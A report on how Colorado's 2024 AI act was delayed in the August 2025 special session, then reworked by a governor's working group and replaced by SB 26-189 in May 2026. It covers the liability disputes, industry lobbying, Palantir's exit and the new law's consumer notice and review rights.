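Businesses had a better argument about the 5% cases. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation testified that developers and deployers each wanted to be responsible for what they controlled. A vendor usually cannot see a customer's hiring data or stop a manager from misusing a score. Under proportional fault, a vendor pays only for its own mistakes, but under joint liability it may also have to pay the damages owed by a bankrupt customer. A startup with a few hundred customers could not easily price that risk. A large software company would have worried instead that lawyers would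 sue it first in every case because it could always pay.

Business groups also warned that joint liability would encourage employers to hand discriminatory decisions to software vendors. This argument is less persuasive, because an employer that could pay would still have owed its 95% share.

Some public bodies also disliked the clause because they were deployers. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer of the governor's technology office, told the committee that the clause could create "substantial legal liability" for the state. Under proportional fault, the state would not have had to pay for a vendor's share of the fault.

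### The safe harbors and the amendment of August 24

Under the introduced bill, a developer was not jointly liable if it could show that the violation resulted from the deployer's misuse of the system and that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent that misuse. The developer also had to show either that it had not intended and could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse, or that its disclosures specifically prohibited the misuse.

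On Sunday Rodriguez proposed a new version without these safe harbors. It made the developer jointly liable for violations of discrimination or consumer protection law if any one of three things was true:

- the deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose;
- the deployer had used it in a way that the developer intended or could reasonably have anticipated;
- the deployer had not materially altered the output with data of its own that involved its independent judgment.

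A company that paid more than its share could have claimed the excess from the other company, with the court deciding each one's percentage of fault.

The safe harbors had only ever covered misuse. A vendor whose hiring tool discriminated when an employer used it as advertised was jointly liable under both the original clause and the amendment. The amendment was milder in two respects, since it covered violations of two kinds of law instead of any law, and it stated a right to recover overpayments. Technology companies still reacted as though it had taken away their main protection, and Simon's later account treats it as the reason the deal collapsed.

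The amendment was harsher than the original text on a vendor whose customer ignored its instructions. For example, a company might sell tenant-screening software under contracts that forbid using it for hiring, and a customer might use it for hiring anyway, without altering the output. Under the original text, the company could have escaped joint liability if it had done all it reasonably could to prevent this. Under the amendment, the third condition alone might have made it jointly liable. Rodriguez said that a developer could still avoid joint liability by proving it had done nothing wrong, but the three conditions do not obviously allow for that.

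The Senate adopted the amendment, but Rodriguez had it removed the same night so he could keep negotiating. The bill passed its preliminary vote without it.

### The deal and its collapse

By the end of Sunday, top Democrats were telling colleagues they had the framework of an agreement. The Colorado Sun described it as a tentative deal among consumer advocates, "some in the tech industry" and others. According to Kiowa County Press, it would have simplified the disclosures further, let consumers correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability.

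The proposed deal began to collapse on Monday morning, mainly over liability. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, the trade group that had asked for a narrower definition of high-risk systems in 2024, said the deal "fell short". Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reported that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision "harmful". The chamber's president, Loren Furman, said the changes would have made Colorado the only state with such a liability system and raised legal risks for all businesses. Joint liability is an old rule that some other states still apply to ordinary injury cases, but no state had written it into a law on AI.

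That afternoon Rodriguez gave up. "It became impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone," he told the Senate. He said that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together, but that "big tech" had refused because it did not want the liability. Titone gave the same account and complained that technology companies had wanted unreasonable influence over the drafting.

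They were right about the issue but not quite right about who objected. The state's main chamber of commerce, which speaks for many companies that only buy software, opposed the clause. TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported a backlash from public bodies too, and groups representing school boards and school executives praised the delay that followed. Some businesses were evidently willing to accept the framework, but Rodriguez overstated the agreement in saying that business as a whole had come together.

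The speed of the process also hurt Rodriguez. A clause that decided who would pay for discrimination passed the Senate on a Sunday night, with a final vote planned for the next morning, but was removed within hours. A company's lawyer who first saw it on Sunday had good reason to advise against it. Bridges, whom Rodriguez had just removed from the committee, still thought he had seen more progress in two and a half days than in the previous two and a half years. If he was right, the negotiators might have reached a deal with another two weeks, though earlier deadlines had also produced bursts of activity followed by postponements.

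With the House bill offering a delay, Rodriguez did not have the votes to pass his rewrite over industry's objections. If he had let his bill die, as he had in May, the only bill left would have been the House bill, which would have delayed the law until October.

### A change of date

Rodriguez instead replaced the entire contents of SB 25B-004 with a postponement of the 2024 act to June 30, 2026.

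The bill's title may explain the date. When Rodriguez introduced the bill, its title already described measures "effective no later than June 30, 2026". A Colorado bill's contents have to match its title, so whether or not Rodriguez intended it, the wording made it hard to amend the bill to delay the act until October or 2027.

June 30 also suited the budget. It is the last day of Colorado's fiscal year, so nearly all the cost of operating under the act would fall after the year with the $783 million deficit. The date was about seven weeks after the end of the 2026 regular session, which gave legislators the whole session to write a replacement. In May, Rodriguez had wanted a deadline during the session. He now conceded that point but kept the date much earlier than Lindstedt wanted.

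The Senate passed the new version 32-2 on Monday, August 25. Titone took her name off it that night, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road", and urged colleagues to vote no. Carter, whose own bill had already become a bill to delay the law, asked for "some breathing room". The House passed the new version 48-14 the next day. All but two of the 14 votes against came from Democrats, The Colorado Sun reported. Some Democrats complained that the legislature was letting the technology lobby bully it.

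The Senate then approved a House amendment that seems only to have removed a leftover phrase about appropriations from the bill's title. The Colorado Sun reports a 29-3 Senate vote, which is probably this second one. The legislature adjourned the same afternoon, and HB 25B-1008 died without a final vote in the House. Polis signed the delay on August 28, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

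The final text of *Senate Bill 25B-004* replaces "February 1, 2026" with "June 30, 2026" throughout the 2024 act. Its only other edits to the act are trivial, such as changing "promulgated" to "adopted". The duty of care, impact assessments, notices, appeals, exemption for small deployers and fines of up to $20,000 per violation did not change. Opponents could have petitioned for a referendum, as they could have if the delay that failed in May had passed, but the new date stood.

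According to the final fiscal note, from September, the delay required no appropriation. Legislators had spent six days on the act, which Polis had called too expensive, but did not change its eventual cost.

### Whether industry won

In *The big winner of the special session*, Bzdek (2025) named the technology industry as the biggest winner. Citing an Axios analysis of state records, he wrote that the industry had hired 150 lobbyists to press Colorado's 100 legislators on the AI bill.

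Simon's *Colorado's AI Act* quotes an analysis that found "more than 100 companies and organizations" hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill. Some of these groups were not technology companies, and some did not oppose the bill. The registrations in FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) include lobbyists for the ACLU of Colorado, who supported the bill, and lobbyists for Amazon and AT&T, who were listed as monitoring it when the session opened. Industry lobbyists probably outnumbered their opponents by a wide margin, since Amazon, large health care companies and TechNet each hired several, but the count does not show by how much. Senator Julie Gonzales, a Democrat, voted for the delay but complained on the Senate floor about the "stunning brunt of AI leverage".

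Simon, writing for lawyers, thought the session was no victory for the industry. Despite a huge effort, the industry did not get a narrower scope, new exemptions or a safe harbor, so companies would face the same law on June 30 that they would have faced on February 1. The delay was only slightly longer than the three months Rodriguez had already offered for some of the consumer provisions.

Simon describes the text of the law correctly, but his argument depends on the law taking effect in June. Keeping the 2024 text also achieved little for the law's supporters. Rodriguez and Titone had come to the session with a bill to repeal the law because they thought they could get something better. They left with the 2024 version, which the governor, the attorney general and the business groups had all either promised to change or demanded changes to.

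Companies had avoided joint liability, which they feared more than anything in the 2024 act, and had gained a delay of almost five months. They did not get the later date that Lindstedt and Carter had proposed, and they still faced the full act if legislators failed again to amend it. But the delay helped them because their position improved as they waited, partly due to federal pressure on state AI laws. Titone had told Denver7 before the session that the dispute was "not really about time", since the federal government no longer wanted any regulation.

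Simon also predicted that the new deadline would make wholesale changes "practically impossible" and that politics had turned against the industry. But the following May, the legislature repealed the act and replaced it with a law that divides liability by each company's share of the fault. Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) listed the rewrite among business's major wins. Bzdek's reading has proved more accurate, even though he relied on a misleading number.

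In August, Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber said some companies were pausing expansions or considering leaving until the state eased the rules. Those companies still had no new rules to plan around. Rodriguez did not say how he would seek an agreement. TSS Colorado expected talks to resume soon after the session, which would give the two sides more than four months before legislators returned on January 14.

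## Why a working group proposed a rewrite in March 2026

Polis restarted the talks on October 13, 2025, seven weeks after the special session, with a letter convening the Colorado AI Policy Working Group. He formed the group because that session had failed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). On March 17, 2026, the group proposed replacing the 2024 act with a narrower law based on notices to consumers, limited human review, and liability divided according to fault.

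Members of the working group gave some of the reasons for a rewrite, and journalists, lawyers and think tanks gave others, including the claim that the act had driven the software company Palantir out of Denver.

### A smaller group, meeting in private

The group first met on Thursday, October 16. It had 19 voting and two non-voting members, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025). The Denver Post reported 18 members in three blocs: developers of AI, agencies and companies that use it, and labor and advocacy groups. The state's main business lobby had proposed a similar format, with a mediator, in August, according to a Post article excerpted in the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *In the News* (2025).

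If the blocs were about equal in size, supporters of stricter rules held roughly a third of the seats. But companies that buy AI and companies that sell it have different interests on liability, so those supporters were not necessarily outnumbered two to one on every issue.

The working group's business members included Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Adam Burrows, a cofounder of Range Ventures, and the Colorado Technology Association. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado and Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, a nonprofit, represented consumers. Roger Gose, the technology director of the Garfield County school district, represented school executives. The governor's office said hospitals also took part, according to MeriTalk's *Revised Colorado AI Framework Wins Governor's Support*.

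| | Task force, 2024–25 | Working group, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | Statute | Governor's letter |
| Members | 26 | 19 voting, 2 non-voting |
| Legislators | Four, including the chair and vice chair | None |
| Lobbyists | Some | None |
| Meetings | Public, with published agendas | Private, with a professional facilitator |
| Result | A report with almost no agreed wording | A draft bill |

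Only five people served on both bodies, including Furman. Rodriguez and Titone, who had led the task force, were not in the new group. In a statement quoted in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state's 2024 law*, Titone said this was "by design because of open meeting laws". She presumably meant that the meetings would have had to be public if legislators had joined. Polis said he wanted the people who knew the issue best to work on it "without elected officials in the room".

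Although the working group had no lobbyists, it still included representatives of the chamber, the technology association and the ACLU, all of which had tried to influence the earlier bills.

Privacy probably made a difference. The Colorado AI Impact Task Force agenda shows that Burrows and Robinson both spoke at its public hearing in October 2024, on separate panels. Speakers at such a hearing have allies listening and good reason to repeat an agreed position. In private, they can ask what the other side would give in return for a concession, and drop the idea if the answer is disappointing.

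The disadvantage is that outsiders can learn who conceded what, and why, only from what members chose to say afterward. No one who could vote on a bill took part in the negotiations.

### The agreement of March 17

The group met more often once the 2026 legislative session began in January, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Its final vote was delayed several times. Coltrain and Klamann reported in The Denver Post's *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that one late dispute was over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers completely. Members were still negotiating other parts of the draft on Monday night, March 16, when Furman suggested another delay.

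Polis announced a "unanimous agreement" the next day. No member had voted against the draft, but nearly all had voted yes with a request for "targeted revisions", and these requests could have conflicted. Burrows was one of the few who accepted the draft as it stood. Furman said the draft "isn't a completely finished product". Robinson called the process of guiding it through the legislature "clear as mud", and the members had not settled how to do it.

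The vote is therefore best understood as agreement that the draft was good enough to send to legislators. It was still a large advance, because the ACLU and the Chamber of Commerce had voted for the same text, whereas the task force had spent six months without agreeing on wording for any of the main disputes.

In October, Furman was optimistic because the new group had no lawmakers or lobbyists and would have a facilitator, which she said she had suggested a year earlier. In March, she said members had talked through their differences and found "alignment with divergent groups in a lot of areas".

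In The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026), Burrows said that he and Sam Gilman, of the Community Economic Defense Project, had acted as go-betweens for the business and consumer groups and were "pretty skeptical at the beginning because people were so divided". Liability and enforcement alone took hundreds of hours of discussion.

The time spent negotiating may explain the working group's proposal better than the facilitator does. In August 2025, negotiators tried to settle in one weekend who would be liable for discrimination, and companies' lawyers had to assess a new liability clause overnight. The working group had five months. The task force also had months, but it spent most of them hearing presentations.

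### Provisions that had to change together

The task force had concluded in 2025 that members could not agree on some definitions until they knew what duties and penalties would follow from them. Polis, who convened the working group, applied the same reasoning at the outset in his October letter. He expected enforcement to be a major subject and asked members to consider it "in the context of the other obligations" on developers and deployers. The members quoted in March spoke about particular disputes and did not give this reason for the rewrite.

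The earlier bills lacked a lasting negotiated agreement. Rodriguez had settled the last pieces of the April 2025 bill himself, and the tentative deal on his August bill lasted less than a day. The April bill amended every section of the act, and the August bill would have replaced most of it, so their failure does not show that piecemeal changes were the problem.

The links between provisions help explain why the group wrote a complete replacement. A consumer group can more easily give up impact assessments if it knows that rejected applicants will get an explanation, and a vendor can more easily accept a duty to disclose if it knows that it will not be liable for its customers' mistakes. Neither can judge such an exchange from a list of separate amendments.

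### The June deadline

The 2024 act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, and the legislative session would end on May 13. Legislators had eight weeks after the agreement to pass the draft into law. Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026) described the draft as "a last-minute overhaul before the session ends in May".

Furman, a member of the group, had called the schedule "aggressive" in October and said she would support another delay if the group failed. A second postponement was therefore conceivable, so failure to reach a deal would not necessarily leave businesses subject to the 2024 act. Companies could not be sure of getting a delay, however, and consumer groups had reason to fear one.

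Coltrain and Klamann wrote that Polis had signed the act under a "broad understanding" that it would be used to force later changes. By that account, the deadline eventually had its intended effect, six weeks after the act was originally supposed to start. Yet legislators had faced deadlines in May and August 2025 without reaching a deal. The deadline explains why the group had to finish in the spring of 2026, but not why its members agreed this time or why they chose these terms.

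### The cost of compliance

Members' clearest objection was the cost of complying. Burrows told The Denver Post that the 2024 act placed "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses". He said it would have affected all of the dozens of companies his firm worked with. Some might only have had to tell users that a chatbot was not human. A startup that built a hiring or lending tool would have had to do much more, because the act did not exempt small developers.

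Gose said that small and medium-sized school districts could not have complied because they lacked the money and staff. He liked the draft partly because it let schools rely on the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, a federal law on student records, instead of creating another process for parents. Under the draft, most of what a district did would no longer require much paperwork.

His objection is harder to dismiss than a software company's because a school district does not sell AI, cannot move to another state, and has to pay for compliance out of its teaching budget. The smallest districts might have qualified for the 2024 act's small-deployer exemption, but they would still have had to provide notices, explanations and appeals.

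The act imposed a duty of reasonable care, so bias in someone else's model was not a violation by itself. Some who complained had misread this duty. The Gazette reported that businesses, schools and hospitals thought the act would penalize them for bias in their systems even if the bias came from an open-source product.

Working group members from both business and education gave cost as a reason for wanting the rewrite, so there is little doubt about the motive. The size of that cost is uncertain, because no one had yet had to comply with the law and nobody had measured the burden.

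### Palantir and the fear of losing employers

On February 17, 2026, Palantir Technologies announced in a short post on X that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. Polis said nobody had told him beforehand. Palantir sells data and AI software, much of it to governments. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the company had been Colorado's largest publicly traded company, worth more than $300 billion.

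Commentators quickly connected Palantir's exit from Colorado to the AI act. Vanessa Rutledge of the free-market Independence Institute wrote in *Palantir's sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (Complete Colorado, 2026) that the company "made no bones about what prompted the move". An editorial in The Denver Gazette (2026) quoted a report that said Palantir had cited Colorado's AI policy in an investor filing "as a reason for its exit".

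Both were referring to Palantir's annual report for 2025, filed on the day of the announcement. In a section on legal risks, Palantir wrote that Colorado had passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems that "mirrors language and several provisions" of the European Union's AI Act. It then mentioned AI laws in California, Utah and Texas, and voluntary commitments that some governments had encouraged. It warned that compliance with "such obligations" may be "difficult, onerous, and costly".

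That passage does not mention the move. The warning covers all of these rules together, and public companies make such statements to tell investors what might go wrong. Palantir had also raised the Colorado act in its report for the previous year, when it was still based in Denver, according to The Denver Gazette's *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy* (2026).

Moving its headquarters to Florida would not have been enough to exempt Palantir from the act, which applied to developers and deployers doing business in Colorado, wherever they were based. Palantir could have avoided the act by giving up the relevant Colorado business.

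Palantir may have had other motives for leaving. Protesters had gathered outside its Denver offices in January over its work for U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The same annual report listed activist protests as a risk, according to the Miami Herald's *Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Here are 5 takeaways*. J.J. Ament, president of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, talked about costs and the general business climate. The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026) blamed Colorado's hostility to business but conceded that the company had given no official reason.

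The economic loss was uncertain too. The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, estimated that the state's output would fall by $178 million if 90 workers left. Polis said Palantir had about 500 employees in the state, while a software company estimated about 87, and nobody knew how many would move. Kelly Caufield, the institute's director, inferred that mounting regulation was a factor in Palantir's decision.

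The group had been meeting for four months when Palantir left, so the departure cannot explain why Polis formed it. The departure may have made members or legislators more anxious to finish. The Sum & Substance reported that people had blamed the act for the move, but it quoted no member saying that Palantir had changed the negotiations.

The broader fear of losing employers was much older, and Polis shared it. Wilson (2026) reported that, after legislators had passed the replacement, he told business leaders it was difficult when a state like Colorado asserted itself "in a way that cuts us off from opportunity". The evidence for an exodus was weaker. According to Denver7's *Departure of Colorado's largest public company, Palantir, could mean economic pain*, the Common Sense Institute had forecast that the act could lead to the loss of 30,000 technology jobs, but this was another prediction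 about a law that was not in force.

A chamber of commerce report attributed a loss of workers to 98 companies that had left Colorado or chosen other states since 2019. That period began five years before Polis signed the act, so the count shows little about the act's effect. PYMNTS also reported that Polis disputed that the state was in decline, saying that "far more" companies were moving in than leaving. He evidently thought that Colorado was still attractive to business and that the act could make it less so.

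### A state on its own

Polis wrote to the working group that "Colorado should not go it alone," repeating a concern from his signing statement. By then the state's position looked worse than it had in 2024. Connecticut's bill had failed after Lamont threatened a veto, and in March 2025 Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act (House Bill 2094), which would have made Virginia the second state with a broad law of this kind.

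The veto hurt the case for the Colorado act because its sponsors had expected other states to adopt something similar. If ten states had required the same impact assessment, a vendor could have prepared one and used it in all ten. With only Colorado requiring it, the vendor had to cover the whole cost from its business in one fairly small market. Companies could also threaten more credibly to avoid one state than ten.

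Polis cited isolation as a reason for caution. Members of the group did not mention Virginia in their public comments in March, so any claim that Virginia's veto directly influenced them is an inference.

But other states also regulated AI. State legislatures enacted 145 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025 (The Next Web, 2026). Texas banned the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but under its law a disparate impact was not enough to prove intent (Roll Call, *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*, 2026). Colorado stood out for combining a duty to prevent discriminatory effects with compulsory assessments for so many kinds of decision.

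California offered another model. In September 2025, its privacy agency finalized rules on risk assessments and on consumers' rights when companies use "automated decision-making technology", with deadlines running from 2026 to 2030, as Palantir noted in its annual report. Polis told the working group to look at California's laws, and the group's draft replaced "high-risk AI system" with California's term. Members may have been trying to bring Colorado's law closer to that of a larger state, though they did not say so publicly.

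### Federal pressure

In May 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Polis endorsed the idea but would have preferred a shorter ban. His spokeswoman said in KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025) that he supported preempting state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out". A moratorium could have stopped Colorado from enforcing the act he had signed a year before.

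Weiser opposed having Congress stop the states from regulating AI, as did attorneys general of both parties from across the country, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. But in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he called on Congress to make "a serious and sustained effort to create a governance framework for AI". He had also asked Colorado's legislators to delay their own act. He and Polis therefore agreed that national rules would be better and that the 2024 act needed work, but Weiser wanted the states to remain free to regulate while Congress decided what to do.

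The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the federal tax and spending bill. Trump then tried to pressure the states without Congress. On December 11, 2025, two months into the working group's talks, he signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department set it up on January 9. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on that list risked losing some federal money, including grants from a $42.5 billion program to expand broadband. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) pointed out that the order did not cancel any state law.

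Trump used Colorado as an example, writing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid differential treatment or impact on protected groups, according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). But Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* states that no Colorado law contained language requiring companies to alter truthful outputs.

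This was correct, but Trump's claim was about the act's possible effect. Suppose a lender's tool predicts defaults accurately but rejects one racial group more often. The lender might adjust the scores to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, making the predictions less accurate. The act did create some incentive to do this, but so does existing discrimination law, and the act covered only differences that were already unlawful. The act also required reasonable care, which a lender could show in other ways, such as removing an input that added little to the predictions, so the result Trump presented as the main danger was unlikely.

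Trump's order may have had little to do with the rewrite. The group had begun work before he signed it, and Furman, a member, told Roll Call in February that she had not seen "a lot of attention paid" to it. She said Democrats controlled the legislature and expected to make their own decisions, and she thought Weiser would fight any federal lawsuit. Her account is fairly good evidence because she represented business and could have gained by telling the other side that the federal government would punish the state unless it gave way.

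After Trump's order, Polis said he was encouraged that Colorado could get the law right with a new bill in 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). He did not present the rewrite as a concession to Trump. Legislators also had some reason to wait and see. A staff briefing, the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that experts thought the order would create administrative obstacles for states but would probably end up in court.

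Federal pressure could still have affected the bargaining. Consumer groups might have accepted a weaker law because they thought a court or Congress could overturn the stronger one, and companies might have held out for more concessions for the same reason. No member publicly gave either explanation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the act in April, so its lawsuit cannot have prompted the proposal, which the group finished in March.

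### The case for trying the law first

The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody could check the predictions about it. Companies had predicted heavy paperwork and lost jobs, while supporters had predicted less discrimination. A year of impact assessments and appeals would have tested both claims, and legislators could then have removed the duties that cost a lot and achieved little. New York City's hiring law had faults, but it did take effect, so researchers could at least see how employers avoided it.

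The other part of this argument is that delay helped the people who wanted the act repealed. Titone had warned in May 2025 that companies given more time would use it to seek repeal. This is plausible because a company that has already paid for a risk management program has less to gain from repeal, and may even want its competitors to bear the same cost. Postponing the act gave companies a reason to put off that spending. It also gave them more time to lobby, while the federal government became more hostile to state AI laws.

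The argument about evidence is strong in principle, but June 2026 would have been a poor time to start testing the act. The governor, the sponsors and Attorney General Phil Weiser had spent two years telling companies that the act would change, and Weiser had put off writing its rules. Many companies would probably have done the minimum, so the test would have provided little evidence of how the act worked when people took it seriously.

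Delay alone also does not explain the loss of the duty of care and the impact assessments. Rodriguez himself had proposed dropping both in August 2025, before the legislature first postponed the act. Government Technology reported that more than 50 civil society organizations supported that bill. They were already willing to give up much of the 2024 act in return for stronger disclosure and liability, though they lost the joint liability clause when the August deal failed.

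A week after the March agreement, 16 labor, consumer and civil rights groups launched the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology to counter what one member called the "outsized influence" of large technology companies. The members included the ACLU of Colorado and the Community Economic Defense Project, which had both taken part in the working group. In their announcement, Towards Justice's *New Organization Will Protect Everyday Coloradans from Tech Overreach* (2026), the groups asked for notice when AI affects a consequential decision, a way to challenge the result, and recourse when companies cause harm. They did not ask legislators to let the 2024 act take effect.

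The announcement also cited a Consumer Reports poll in which 72% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in job screening and interviews, and 66% with AI in loan decisions. The poll suggests that the public would support some protection, but it isn't evidence for preferring the 2024 act to the group's draft.

Rodriguez had said in August 2025 that people asking for changes only wanted to kill his policy, but he was less suspicious of the working group's proposal. In KUNC's March 2026 story on the recommendations, he said his priorities were that consumers know about a decision and have a chance to correct it, and that he wanted the law to have teeth. On March 18 he told Axios that the members had kept the important provisions on transparency and discrimination. He still wanted to vet the draft, but he was willing to sponsor it.

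## What the rewrite changed and how it became law

The working group's draft would have replaced the entire 2024 act with a shorter list of duties. SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14, 2026, follows the draft closely, often word for word. Under both texts, companies no longer have to look for discrimination in their software before they use it. They have to tell people when software will influence an important decision and explain any decision that goes against someone. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the case.

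### The March draft and the old disputes

When the task force ended in 2025, its members firmly disagreed on seven issues. The table shows how the Colorado AI Policy Work Group settled each one in *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), and how the Colorado General Assembly then handled it in *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Disputed issue | March 2026 draft | SB 26-189 |
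|---|---|---|
| "Substantial factor" | Replaced by "materially influences": more than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome | Same |
| Duty of care | Dropped | Dropped |
| Small-business exemption | None | None |
| Right to cure | 90 days, with no expiry date | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible; expires in 2030 |
| Trade secrets | Protected, but a company must say when it withholds something | Same |
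| Right to appeal | A person may request human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | The company must provide it on request, with the same limit |
| Attorney general's rules and the start date | Rules on explanations required by December 31, 2026; start on January 1, 2027 | Rules on correction and human review also required, all by January 1, 2027; same start |

Both texts dropped the duty of care, along with the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports of discrimination to the attorney general. Neither replaced them with the ban on discriminatory systems that consumer and labor groups had wanted. Both leave discrimination to existing law and don't even define algorithmic discrimination. With the most expensive duties gone, there was also much less reason to argue about which small businesses to exempt.

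The new term, "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), is broader than the old one in one respect. The 2024 act covered systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. ADMT is any technology that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output that someone uses to help make a decision about a person. An old lending scorecard with fixed rules would qualify. The Colorado Technology Association had complained in 2024 that the definition of AI could cover all software, but its members later accepted a definition that does not require AI. The exceptions include calculators, firewalls, and tools that only summarize or organize information for a human reader.

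To be covered by the law, the technology must "materially influence" a consequential decision. Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) described this as a higher bar than the 2024 act's "substantial factor", under which the output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering it. It is probably only slightly higher, because the definition of "materially influence" counts ranking, scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome. An employer that reads only the résumés a tool ranks highest would meet either test. The two tests could give different results if a manager glances at a score but would have decided the same way without it.

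Some technology companies still thought the law's threshold for coverage was too low. CCIA (2026), a trade group for computer and communications companies, pointed out that California's rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

The working group dropped legal services from the list of covered decisions, reducing it from eight subjects to seven. The list still includes insurance and health care, but exemptions remove many of the businesses that make those decisions. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Hospitals are mostly exempt except as employers, though they must give patients a general notice that they use such technology, and fuller disclosures if software helps decide who gets financial assistance. If a hospital used a tool to deny a patient a treatment, this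 law would therefore usually not entitle her to an explanation.

In 2024, industry had asked for creditors to be exempted entirely, but the working group only let them combine the state notice with the one that federal credit law already requires. Banks did get the exclusion for fraud prevention that their association had requested in May 2025.

The draft dropped the liability clause that had caused the August 2025 deal to fail. In a suit over unlawful discrimination, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. Neither text creates joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. A developer is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This protects developers better than Rodriguez's original safe harbor of August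 2025, which also required them to show they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

In return, consumer groups and small deployers got a useful rule that a contract between a developer and a deployer generally cannot shift one party's liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other. Without this rule, a large vendor could have accepted its share of fault in court and then recovered the money from the customer under the terms of sale. The other terms of these contracts remain enforceable, so The Sum & Substance was only partly right when it reported in March that the framework left the contracts enforceable. Either party can also buy insurance.

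Only the attorney general can enforce the notices and consumer rights. The draft gave individuals no new right to sue, which pleased Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Businesses thus kept a protection they already had under the 2024 act, which did not let individuals sue either.

### Where the act departs from the draft

Legislators made several changes that favored consumers, the largest of them to the right to cure. The working group would have given every business 90 days to fix a violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The act gives 60 days, and only if the attorney general considers a cure possible. The right expires on January 1, 2030, three years after the law takes effect. Rodriguez added the expiry date so that companies would not have a permanent way to avoid penalties, according to The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing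 kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026).

The act is gentler than the draft toward companies that cure a violation. Under the draft, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order changes after the cure. The act says only that he may sue if a company fails to cure the violation, which suggests that he can't sue after a timely cure.

The act also requires the attorney general to report every January, starting in 2028, on how many cure periods the office offered and how many businesses failed to fix the violation in time. But this requirement is in the subsection that expires in 2030, so legislators will get only two reports unless they extend it. Two reports should still be enough for them to see whether companies are using the period to fix problems or doing nothing until they are caught.

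Legislators strengthened human review by requiring the company to provide it on request. Under the draft, a person "may request" a review, but the text did not explicitly require the company to agree. Both versions require the reviewer to have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the work, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

They also closed a gap in the right to correct data. The draft relied on the correction process in Colorado's privacy law, which excludes job applicants and employees from its definition of a consumer. The working group had included both in its own definition, but a company could have argued that the privacy law's exclusion still applied, so the act states that it does not.

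Other changes helped industry. The act exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration, whereas the draft had exempted only drug companies' research. The draft would have covered most facial recognition even when it was used to prevent fraud, but the act's exclusion for fraud prevention has no such limit. The act also excuses a deployer from giving details about a tool if the developer never supplied them. A developer that ignores its own duties could leave a rejected applicant with very little information, although the attorney general could take action against the developer.

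The rewrite both widened and narrowed the hospital exemption. Hospitals are still subject to the section on liability, and a health care provider is exempt only if it operates from a location in Colorado. An online clinic based entirely in another state would have to follow the whole law.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company with 200 employees buys software that ranks job applicants. The software misreads one applicant's résumé, records a three-year work gap she never had, and ranks her 90th. The recruiter reads only the top 20 résumés and rejects everyone else.

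| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, when it sells the software | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; documents on uses, limits, training data and tests for discrimination; a public statement | Documents on uses, limits and training data, with instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Vendor, later | A report to customers and the attorney general within 90 days of learning of discrimination | Notice to customers of important updates |
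| Employer, while using it | Reasonable care; a risk program; a yearly impact assessment; a website statement | Records, kept for three years |
| Employer, before the decision | Notice that the software will play a part, and why | Notice that it uses the software, which can be a link or posting near the application form |
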